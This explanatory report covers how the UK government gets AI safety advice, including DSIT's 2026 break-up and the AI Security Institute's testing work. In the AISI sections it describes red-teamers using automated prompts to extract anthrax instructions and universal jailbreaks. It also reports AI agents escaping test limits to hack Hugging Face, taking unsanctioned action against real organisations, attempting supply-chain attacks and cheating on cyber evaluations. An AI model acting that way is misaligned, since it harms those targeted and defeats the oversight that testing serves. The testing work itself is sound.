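# How the UK government gets technical advice on AI safety: DSIT, the AI Security Institute and the bodies that took over DSIT's work

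## Who makes AI safety policy in the UK government

AI safety policy aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. In the United Kingdom it mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led this work from February 2023 to July 2026, when Andy Burnham broke it up in his first days as Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, is now responsible for AI strategy and for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's research body for testing advanced AI.

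AI safety policy covers research, testing, legislation, incident response and international agreements. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Burnham's announcements to MPs on 30 November 2026, which touch on nearly all of these. The Budget had committed another £500 million to a package ranging from testing frontier AI to protecting schools, hospitals and councils from cyber attack, though how much of it pays for testing is not stated. Burnham offered AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. He promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI tools had enabled, he ordered an investigation and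 a review of every department's cyber defences. He also wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

The bill is a cyber-security law, though, and does not address whether frontier AI developers should have legal duties of their own. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether the government still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory ones.

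### Advising and deciding

A department is an organisation of civil servants, with its own budget and responsibilities, that works for one or more ministers. A minister is a politician, nearly always an MP or a member of the House of Lords, whom the Prime Minister picks to run a department or part of one. The minister in charge is usually called the secretary of state, and ministers of state and parliamentary under-secretaries rank below. Civil servants, also called officials, keep their jobs when governments change. They draw up options for ministers and carry out what ministers choose. The most senior official in a department is its permanent secretary. The Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) records a hearing on DSIT that March with two ministers, Liz Kendall (secretary of state) and Lord Vallance (minister of state), and one official, Emran Mian (permanent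 secretary).

Advisers give ministers informed views but have no power to decide. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, became an adviser under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. According to the government's notice, *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), he would work unpaid and report to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. All his listed duties were advisory or representative, such as advising on how to grow the AI sector and attract talent.

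Regulators hold legal powers over an industry, and ministers can press them but cannot usually dictate their rulings. In a template letter of 28 January, the technology and business secretaries thanked regulators for putting growth at the heart of their operations and urged them to keep up the momentum (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). The Chancellor co-signed a letter of the same date to the Bank of England about AI in financial services. Breeden and Woods (2026) replied on 1 April for the Bank and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, in *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*.

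AISI's researchers advise on policy but do not decide it. They can find that a model is dangerous, but only ministers can put a bill before Parliament, ask the Treasury for money or commit the country to an agreement. The division between advising and deciding is less clear in practice, because officials who choose which options reach a minister have already made part of the decision. Still, it is the reason to distinguish the delivery or publication of technical advice from its uptake, meaning its use in a government decision.

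### DSIT from 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy was responsible for science and research, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was responsible for digital policy. In February 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, combined these areas in a new department, DSIT, with the stated aim of making Britain a "science and technology superpower by 2030". Heloise Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government think tank, regards this as a rare example of a well-thought-out reorganisation. It brought related policy areas together, business and the science community welcomed it, and it showed other countries which sectors Britain meant to prioritise.

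Two groups in the new department worked on AI. Policy officials worked on regulation and published a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans) in March 2023. Ministers also set up a Foundation Model Taskforce to "drive forward critical work on AI safety and research", according to *AI Council*, a July 2023 notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then DSIT also had an AI Opportunities Unit, which focused on growth. The people who tested models, the people who wrote policy on regulating them and the people who wanted more companies to build and use them therefore all answered to one secretary of state, and disagreements among them could be settled within the department.

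DSIT also kept growing. Claire Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, the professional body for IT, recalls that one of Labour's first decisions in 2024 was to move the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and runs digital public services, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team that builds AI tools for public services, moved with it. A year later Starmer (2025), in *Machinery of Government*, a written statement to Parliament, also moved responsibility for government and public sector cyber security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, so that it could sit within GDS. By the summer of 2025, DSIT led nearly all the government's work on AI outside defence and intelligence.

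### The break-up of July 2026

Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. The next day Baroness Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, announced on his behalf a long list of "machinery of government changes". Whitehall uses this term for transfers of responsibilities between departments, which a Prime Minister can make without asking Parliament to pass a new law. Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that the changes were to take practical effect that day wherever possible.

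DSIT's work went to the Cabinet Office and two existing departments, both of which were renamed. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and the culture department went back to its pre-2023 name, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The table follows the government's fact sheet of 22 July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*. The position of i.AI comes from Dunlop's article.

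| Function | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI adoption in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI Security Institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | BIST |
| Government Digital Service, including i.AI | DSIT | DCMS |
| Telecoms | DSIT | DCMS |
| Online safety | DSIT | DCMS |

GDS moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2024, and then to DCMS in 2026. The government cyber-security work that Starmer moved in 2025 does not appear in the fact sheet, but he had placed it within GDS, so it presumably went to DCMS too. If so, the officials who study what AI models can do in a cyber attack and the officials who defend government systems against one were in the same department until July and are now in different ones.

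Burnham also reorganised the centre of government by creating the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC), which contains No 10, a new "No.10 North" for regional growth, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Dame Antonia Romeo, who as cabinet secretary is the country's most senior civil servant, leads the OPMC. Louise Haigh, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, was expected to provide political leadership.

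It is not quite clear whether AISI now belongs to the OPMC or the wider Cabinet Office. The fact sheet and Smith's statement give its destination as the Cabinet Office, but *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026) placed it in the OPMC a few days later. Both may be right, since the OPMC contains the core of the Cabinet Office, but a body of advisers gains more from a place among the Prime Minister's own staff than from one in the wider department. AISI's website does not settle the question. On 1 December, the page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described AISI as part of DSIT, which had ceased to exist four months earlier.

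### The AI minister, the AI Taskforce and the Cabinet committee

Kanishka Narayan is the minister for AI. He had held a junior version of the job in DSIT since September 2025, combined with online safety. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports his promotion. The official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), gives his rank as minister of state, jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST, and says he "will attend Cabinet". He is not a full member of Cabinet and does not head a department. Haigh is above him in the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds is above him in BIST. He has no post in DCMS, where Lisa Nandy is secretary of state and where online safety, formerly half of his brief, now sits with GDS.

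AI therefore had its own minister in the Cabinet, but no longer a secretary of state who led a whole technology department. Burnham told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding of AI far above its level a few months earlier. The Prime Minister was judging his own appointment, though his admission of earlier doubt makes the praise a little more interesting.

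The AI Taskforce is a team of OPMC officials tasked with driving the government's overall AI strategy. Its chair, Lord Vallance, was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, led the creation of the Vaccines Taskforce in 2020 and was science minister in DSIT until the week before his appointment. According to Markson, the taskforce reports to Romeo and Narayan, while Vallance reports directly to Burnham. A prime ministerial adviser on AI also supports the team. The AI Taskforce is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce, which the Cabinet Office credits with showing what an "empowered unit" can do when it answers clearly to the Prime Minister.

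The taskforce's published remit does not mention safety. The Cabinet Office said the taskforce's purpose was to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country", and put it in charge of AI adoption across the public sector. Its members may still consider risk, but the unit with the most direct line to the Prime Minister on AI has the job of promoting the technology. AISI, which is responsible for finding out what might go wrong with AI, arrived at the centre of government as a separate body.

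On 30 November 2026, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers that acts for the whole Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees* explains that these committees can make collective decisions that bind every department, and that the Prime Minister decides who sits on them and what they cover. The new committee can therefore make such decisions, while AISI and the taskforce cannot. If AISI advised that some kind of model needed new controls, and the business department objected to the cost, ministers could settle the disagreement in the committee.

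It is less clear how the committee will work, because 10 Downing Street named only its chair and gave no terms of reference. As of 21 November, the Cabinet Office's public list of committees had not been updated since 23 September, two months before the announcement. It is also unclear what will happen to an older committee with an overlapping subject, the Digital and Technology Committee, which the Institute for Government records as having replaced the Science and Technology Committee in November 2025. The May 2026 edition of the *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* shows that it had four members, with Starmer as chair. One of the four was the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, a post that no longer exists. Its terms of reference were a single line, "to consider matters related to digital transformation and technology". A Prime Minister was therefore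 already chairing a technology committee while DSIT existed, but Burnham's committee differs in that it deals only with AI.

### The dispute over abolishing DSIT

Burnham's ministers argued that technology and innovation are "not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of all industry, culture and public services, so a separate department for them makes little sense and each function belongs with the ministers who will use it. They also argued that AI matters to every department, and that only the Prime Minister's own office can get every department to act. Bill Mitchell, a BCS fellow whom Penketh quotes, called a Cabinet-level minister for AI an "overdue recognition" of the subject's importance across government, but he also warned of disruption to the governance of AI.

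The fact sheet justifies the changes almost entirely by the need to adopt AI across the civil service. It cites the "urgency of delivering that transformation" and announces the transfer of AI strategy, public-sector adoption and AISI together "to deliver this step change". It gives no separate reason for moving AISI, which tests frontier models for danger, to the Cabinet Office. One decent reason is that advice on a national emergency passes through fewer people if the advisers work near the Prime Minister. Another is that AISI's findings matter to defence, health and policing as much as to science. But ministers did not publish these reasons at the time, and Burnham's speech about keeping humans in control of AI came four months later.

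Dunlop thinks the change is a mistake. Her first objection is that reorganising a department takes years to bring benefits, and DSIT had only just come through its own difficult start when Burnham made its staff begin again. The costs include new IT, aligning the salaries of merging groups of civil servants, and a less visible loss of productivity. She writes that they can reach hundreds of millions of pounds, but this is a general estimate, for which she cites a 2019 Institute for Government report, and not a costing of the end of DSIT. The fact sheet gives no costing either.

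Her other complaint is more directly about AI. AI is a broad and poorly defined field, and DSIT could consider it alongside other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's own digital services. Narayan now has responsibilities in two departments, but neither hosts GDS or i.AI, so the ministers and officials in charge of getting AI into public services do not control the engineers who build it. Dunlop also doubts that being at the centre of government helps much, since GDS spent years in the Cabinet Office and struggled to transform the rest of government from there.

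The Institute for Government supports part of what Burnham did. Its commission on the centre of government recommended something like the OPMC in 2024, and its chief executive, Hannah White, called the decision "long overdue", as Markson reported. This is consistent with objecting to DSIT's abolition, because a Prime Minister can strengthen his own office and still keep the technology department. Dunlop would have preferred roughly that. She argues that if DSIT lacked influence, Burnham should have backed it.

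Dunlop concedes the government's best point, which is that DSIT lacked weight, at least early on, when it "struggled to exercise clout across government". The two sides disagree about where clout comes from. The government thinks a team in the Prime Minister's office has it automatically because of its position, while Dunlop thinks it comes from the Prime Minister's support, which a department can also have. Times Higher Education's *Andy Burnham rings the changes in Whitehall* (2026) is closer to Dunlop's view. It says that scrapping DSIT after three years wastes time but that the "clout and aptitude of ministers" matter more. The international AI Safety Summit that Sunak held at Bletchley Park in 2023 also gives her view some support, because DSIT was newly in charge of AI and Sunak did not need to have the subject in his own office to act on it. If a Prime Minister does not care about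 the subject, a secretary of state with a department can still keep work on it going, but it is not obvious that a unit inside the Prime Minister's office could do the same.

The critics have the stronger evidence on short-term disruption. On 3 August, two weeks after the announcement, Onwurah wrote to the three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams were going. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) quotes her complaint that a list had appeared in the press but "remains unconfirmed", which worried both her committee and the thousands of civil servants affected. She also saw merit in the "big picture idea" of spreading technology policy across government. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. BCS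 was leading a government-backed consortium, launched in the week of the reshuffle, to turn AI auditing into a recognised profession, and did not know where in government it would sit. All this dates from the first weeks, when confusion is normal, and none of it shows that work on AI safety stopped or slowed.

On the other hand, the Prime Minister is evidently paying attention to AI. By late November, AISI's directors had written to him personally about the risks of AI, he had read their letter aloud to MPs, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over a weekend. The new structure was meant to provide this kind of access. But the Hugging Face breach and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had happened in the meantime, and they would have got a Prime Minister's attention under almost any arrangement of departments. Four months is also too short to tell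 whether access has changed decisions.

Now that the change has been made, Dunlop advises Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities. This is pressing for AI safety because the published reporting lines do not make clear who would turn a warning from AISI into a proposal for ministers to decide on. Narayan is the minister for AI, Haigh is the senior minister in the department that owns AISI, Romeo runs the office around them, and Vallance has his own line to the Prime Minister.

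## The AI Security Institute: testing models as a form of advice

A warning from AISI usually starts as a test result. Its staff give an AI model a series of tasks, measure how well it does, and tell the developer and the government what they found. AISI has no legal power over the models it tests, so others decide what to do about the findings.

### Evaluation, advice and regulation

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded the institute, defines evaluations as "systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties". These properties include a model's abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The tests have no pass mark. They produce a description of the model, for example that it solved half of the hacking tasks suited to a beginner. DSIT also ruled out declaring any system "safe", because a test can miss a capability and cannot guarantee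 that a safeguard will work.

Advice means telling a decision-maker what a finding implies or what to do about it. AISI advises developers by recommending ways to reduce risk, as Narayan confirmed in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also advises ministers and officials, and neither they nor developers have to follow its advice.

AISI has no power to make or enforce binding rules. It cannot approve a model, block its release or fine its developer. By contrast, a medicines regulator can refuse to license a drug, and the Information Commissioner's Office can fine a company that mishandles personal data. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Narayan made the same distinction in the Commons exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, listing AISI as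 "deep capability in Government" and, separately, "robust regulation at the point of use". Under the latter, existing regulators oversee what a bank or a hospital does with AI, but the underlying model needs no licence before it goes on sale. Ministers have made a narrow exception for models built to produce child sexual abuse material. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *AI Safety* (2025), Narayan told MPs of a new criminal offence covering these models, but the police and the courts enforce criminal law, not AISI.

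These distinctions matter most when time is short. Suppose that three days before a release, AISI finds that a new model gives expert help with cyber attacks to anyone who gets round its safeguards with a simple trick. AISI would tell the developer, which supplied the model and is the only one that can fix it. It would also tell officials in the Cabinet Office and probably the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helps protect British networks and works with AISI on cyber risk. If AISI had run the test jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government would know too.

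The developer could then fix the flaw, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. Burnham could phone its chief executive, and a call from a Prime Minister carries weight, but he would be asking a favour, because the companies' safety commitments are voluntary. The NCSC could warn likely targets. Parliament could pass a law, but that would take longer than three days. AISI could publish its findings, but this would tell attackers about the flaw before anyone had fixed it, and developers might be less willing to hand over the next model. The people who understand the danger best therefore have to leave the decision to the developer, which has a commercial reason to release the model.

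This arrangement was deliberate. DSIT expected companies to respond to the institute's findings by "taking action where governments identify potential risks", and in 2023 it was still developing processes for that. One advantage is that a company has less reason to hide a problem from a tester who cannot punish it. But the arrangement depends on the developer agreeing that the problem is serious enough to justify a delay. Ministers no longer seem to consider the matter settled. On 12 October 2026, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government announced that it was examining stronger legal protections and preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems.

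### From the Frontier AI Taskforce to AISI

AISI grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled, in a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in May 2026, that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". In April 2023 he and his technology secretary announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million.

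The taskforce was set up to research the safety of advanced AI, find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. In November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned the taskforce's research team into a permanent AI Safety Institute and left the other two jobs with policy officials in DSIT. The new institute therefore did not have to promote the technology it tested. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had chaired the taskforce, stayed on as chair. DSIT gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they told Parliament that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

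DSIT gave several reasons why the government needed its own technical staff. Most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. The companies were also under commercial pressure. Some tests required secret knowledge, because nobody can judge whether a chatbot's advice about a weapon is accurate without knowing how the weapon works. Ministers also could not write sensible rules for a technology that their officials did not understand.

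The point about secrecy is the hardest to rebut, because a university or a private auditor could not easily get the same clearance. The point about verification is weaker than it looks, because a government laboratory can check a company's claims only if the company gives it access, and in 2023 the leading developers had only pledged "priority access" to their systems. Employing good scientists helps AISI understand a model once it has access, but does not secure that access. AISI can test open-weight models without permission, because their developers publish the parameters that make them work.

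The institute's leaders mostly came from the intelligence agencies, AI companies and universities. In June 2026 AISI still listed Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director, but in December de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham as directors. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team. Its advisory board of specialists in national security and machine learning includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers.

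### How a pre-deployment test works

By February 2024, AISI had begun pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before its developer releases it to the public. AISI needs the developer's permission to access the model, and DSIT (2026) reported in its last annual report that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI's staff usually send questions and tasks to the model over a connection that the company provides, and they do not hold a copy of it. Sometimes they get a version with different safeguards from the public one, which helps them separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. They often cannot train the model further, as a determined attacker with a stolen copy could. It is not quite clear how much else they learn. AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, but The Indian Express reported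 that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

AISI next chooses which dangers to test for. *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is best placed to study. It covers cyber attacks, dangerous science, crime, the manipulation of people, systems that act outside human control, and the wider effects of AI on society. For cyber attacks, AISI's researchers and security officials begin with a harmful scenario, such as an attack on essential infrastructure, and work out which skills a model would need to make it possible and how expert the human attacker would have to be. They then build tests for the skills the model would need.

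Most of the tests are automated. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, the hardest of which require roughly the skill of a professional. The model answers questions in some tests and works as an agent in others, using software tools and taking many steps towards a goal without help. Automated tests are quick to run, which is useful before a release, but they often fail to find the limit of what a model can do, because a skilled attacker would adapt when something did not work.

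Specialists therefore probe the model by hand. Teams that combine cyber and AI expertise test how hard a task it can manage and how little human help it needs. A separate "red team" acts as an attacker and tries to get round the safeguards. The New York Times reporter watched four of AISI's experts ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

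AISI shares the results with the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the newspaper. This is the most direct use of AISI's work, and it can make a model safer without any minister's involvement. Outsiders cannot easily check how often that happens, because they would need AISI and the companies to publish both the flaw and the repair.

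The findings also go to officials. AISI calls this "state awareness" and names the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security partners as its main audience. It hopes policymakers who know what models can do will intervene more precisely. MPs outside the government may have to wait longer. In 2026 the Business and Trade Committee, which was investigating AI and the future of work, complained that it had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting. AISI then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess, when the committee's members were unavailable.

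The last step is deciding what to publish. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies. It withholds the details of its most dangerous tests because they could help an attacker. This is reasonable, but it means the public has to trust AISI's account of those tests.

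Other researchers can at least use the same software as AISI, which made Inspect, its framework for building and running evaluations, freely available in spring 2024. A researcher can use it to give a model tasks and tools, run long exchanges with it and have another model grade the answers. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests and a tool for analysing agents' transcripts. With Inspect, a university or a foreign government can repeat a published test instead of writing its own, though the software does not provide access to unreleased models.

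### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI had been testing models for two years before it published a general account of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. It shows how the best results changed over time but does not name the models or their developers.

Each model attempted each task ten times, unless a chart's caption gives another number. A model that succeeded three times out of ten scored 0.3 on that task, and its overall score is the average over all the tasks. To show how uncertain this average is, AISI gives a standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the task scores (how widely they vary) and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 0.04, or four percentage points. The standard error reflects how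 much the average could vary by chance with a different set of tasks, but it does not show whether the tasks resemble a real attack.

In cyber security, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and on about 50% two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, the kind that normally requires ten years of experience. Longer attacks were still difficult for models. AISI built a simulated computer network in which an attacker had to pass nine stages, and presented results for the first three. Models were getting better at the easiest of these but rarely completed the other two.

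The biology results compare models with people who have doctorates or equivalent experience. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which the human experts averaged 38%. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61% of the available marks. On questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, or roughly 83%. These are large leads, but "90% better than human experts" could be mistaken for a near-perfect score. Other AI models marked the troubleshooting answers, and AISI acknowledges that checking the quality of such automatic graders is still a significant part of its work.

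A study of non-experts is more informative about danger. AISI asked people without relevant training to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If one in five had succeeded with the internet alone, a little over half would have succeeded with AI. Writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, although AISI reports that in its internal studies novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

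AISI's red team found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. In some cases, these jailbreaks became harder to find. On one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. On another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

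The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That is a generous reading, because the figure compares only one pair of systems. Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found much less progress in others. The safeguards on some recent models could still be bypassed with basic tricks that anyone could look up. More capable models were not noticeably better protected, as the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them.

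AISI acknowledges that success in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world, and that its staff may also have underestimated what the models could do. When staff improved the tools and instructions used with one model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points without any change to the model itself.

Some of the findings aged quickly. By May 2026 AISI had reported a significant improvement by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated multi-step attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one from start to finish. In February AISI had introduced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of expert labour counted in the Trends Report may no longer be a good measure of protection. It also found that letting an agent use more computing changes how capable the agent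 appears. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect skill at finding shortcuts.

The biggest change concerns models that act without permission. In December 2025 the government said that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". In the summer of 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. In October it published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers it relies on. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and acknowledges that work remains. The incident is awkward for AISI, which exists to minimise surprise, but it would have learned less if it had avoided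 dangerous testing.

Testing continued after the move to the Cabinet Office. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October Narayan confirmed that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models. AISI had promised regular editions of the Trends Report but had not announced a second one on its blog by 26 October.

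### Why the report makes no recommendations

The government's press release states that the Trends Report is "not intended to make policy recommendations" but gives no reason. The choice fits the institute's founding terms, under which it informs regulation but does not determine it, and civil servants' usual practice of advising ministers in private. AISI is part of the government, so if it publicly called for a law that ministers opposed, one part of the government would be publicly contradicting another.

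This restraint gives the institute some credibility. A minister who favours regulation, one who opposes it and a foreign government with quite different laws can all accept that models now solve half of the apprentice-level tasks. Developers may also find it easier to open their models to a scientific body than to one that campaigns for restrictions on them. AISI does not give this as a reason for its restraint, but it needs developers' cooperation for almost everything it does before a model is released.

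The drawback is that nobody has to respond. If AISI had recommended compulsory testing above some level of capability, ministers would have had to accept the proposal, reject it or be seen to avoid it. They do not have to respond to a figure of 50%, and the figure alone does not show whether the result is alarming or at what level the government ought to act. AISI's scientists are better placed than most people to suggest such a threshold. They may well do so in private, but then the public cannot tell whether ministers ignored good advice or never received it. Leaving out the names of the models has a similar effect, because customers learn that some companies' safeguards are weak but not which companies are responsible for them.

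AISI has since become less reticent. On 12 October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, and its directors later wrote to Burnham about the risks. The practices are for companies to adopt, so AISI still was not telling ministers in public what to legislate. But describing good practice goes further than only reporting scores, and a future regulator could turn AISI's description into a rule.

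### Staff and money

Published headcounts for AISI don't all count the same staff. DSIT reported in July 2026 that AISI had grown to "over a 100 technical staff", and AISI's website gives the same figure. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build and run the tests. The website lists policy, operations and strategy teams separately and does not give their size. The New York Times wrote of "roughly 100 employees", probably treating the technical figure as the total. Another page on AISI's website still gives "over 30 technical staff", a figure from about May 2024.

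A figure of about 250 also circulates. It could be right if it covers everyone who works at the institute, but neither official source gives a total. "Over 100" is the better number for judging how much testing AISI can do, though the institute's total staff is certainly larger than that.

AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Larger sums in the press appear to cover several years. Mint's *AI oversight* mentions £240 million from the government in 2025, a little over three and a half years of funding at the current rate. The New York Times gives £360 million without stating a period. Both put the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year.

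The October 2026 Budget added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money as paying for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, but does not give the number of years it covers. The money would nearly triple AISI's budget if it were all for a single year, but would add £40 million a year if spread over three.

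This is also the part of Burnham's £500 million package that goes to AISI. The table lists the main AI security items. The last item comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), and the others come from the Treasury's release.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing treatments |
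| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend against cyber attacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue agents |

The first four items add up to £415 million, the figure for AI security in *Budget Bytes* (2026) by the trade association techUK. The last item brings the total to £455 million. The rest of the £500 million may be other cyber spending, since Professional Security reports £154 million for cyber defences in all, but Downing Street did not publish a breakdown. Higher totals also include money for growth. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) put the whole AI package at more than £600 million, and techUK put it at more than £700 million.

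Two of the new bodies will do work closely related to AISI's. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes as an independent non-profit organisation. The Lab will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccine development, whereas AISI measures how much a model could help someone cause an outbreak. The National Agentic Security Unit will deal with agents that have already escaped control. AISI has studied such escapes mainly in tests, and the unit's investigators will presumably need its expertise.

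## Scientific advisers, the College of Experts and personal advisers

A minister who receives AISI's test results needs someone to explain how far to trust them and what the options are. Until July 2026, DSIT had a chief scientific adviser on its staff and a panel of outside experts who each offered a few days a year. Prime Ministers also picked their own AI advisers, who have probably mattered most because they could speak to the Prime Minister directly.

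### Who appoints an adviser and who hears the advice

A chief scientific adviser is the senior scientist in a department, who advises its ministers and officials and checks how they use evidence. Members of an expert panel keep their jobs elsewhere, usually in universities, and help when officials ask. A personal adviser works for one or sometimes two politicians, who decide how to use the advice and whether to share it.

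| Adviser | Who chooses them | Whom they answer to | Is the advice public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientific adviser | The department, as a civil service appointment | Its ministers and senior officials | Mostly not |
| Member of an expert panel | The department, often after open applications | Nobody day to day, though they advise the chief scientific adviser and policy teams | Formal committees usually publish theirs, informal panels usually do not |
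| Personal expert adviser | The Prime Minister or a minister | The same politician | Rarely |
| Special adviser | A minister, with the Prime Minister's approval | The same minister | No |

Special advisers are political appointees employed as temporary civil servants. They are exempt from the usual duty of impartiality, so they can help a minister with party politics and the press as well as policy. They normally leave when the minister does. The Prime Minister's chief of staff usually oversees their work across government, according to the Institute for Government's *Downing Street chief of staff*. An expert adviser in an ordinary civil service post has to be impartial and can in principle stay on under the next government.

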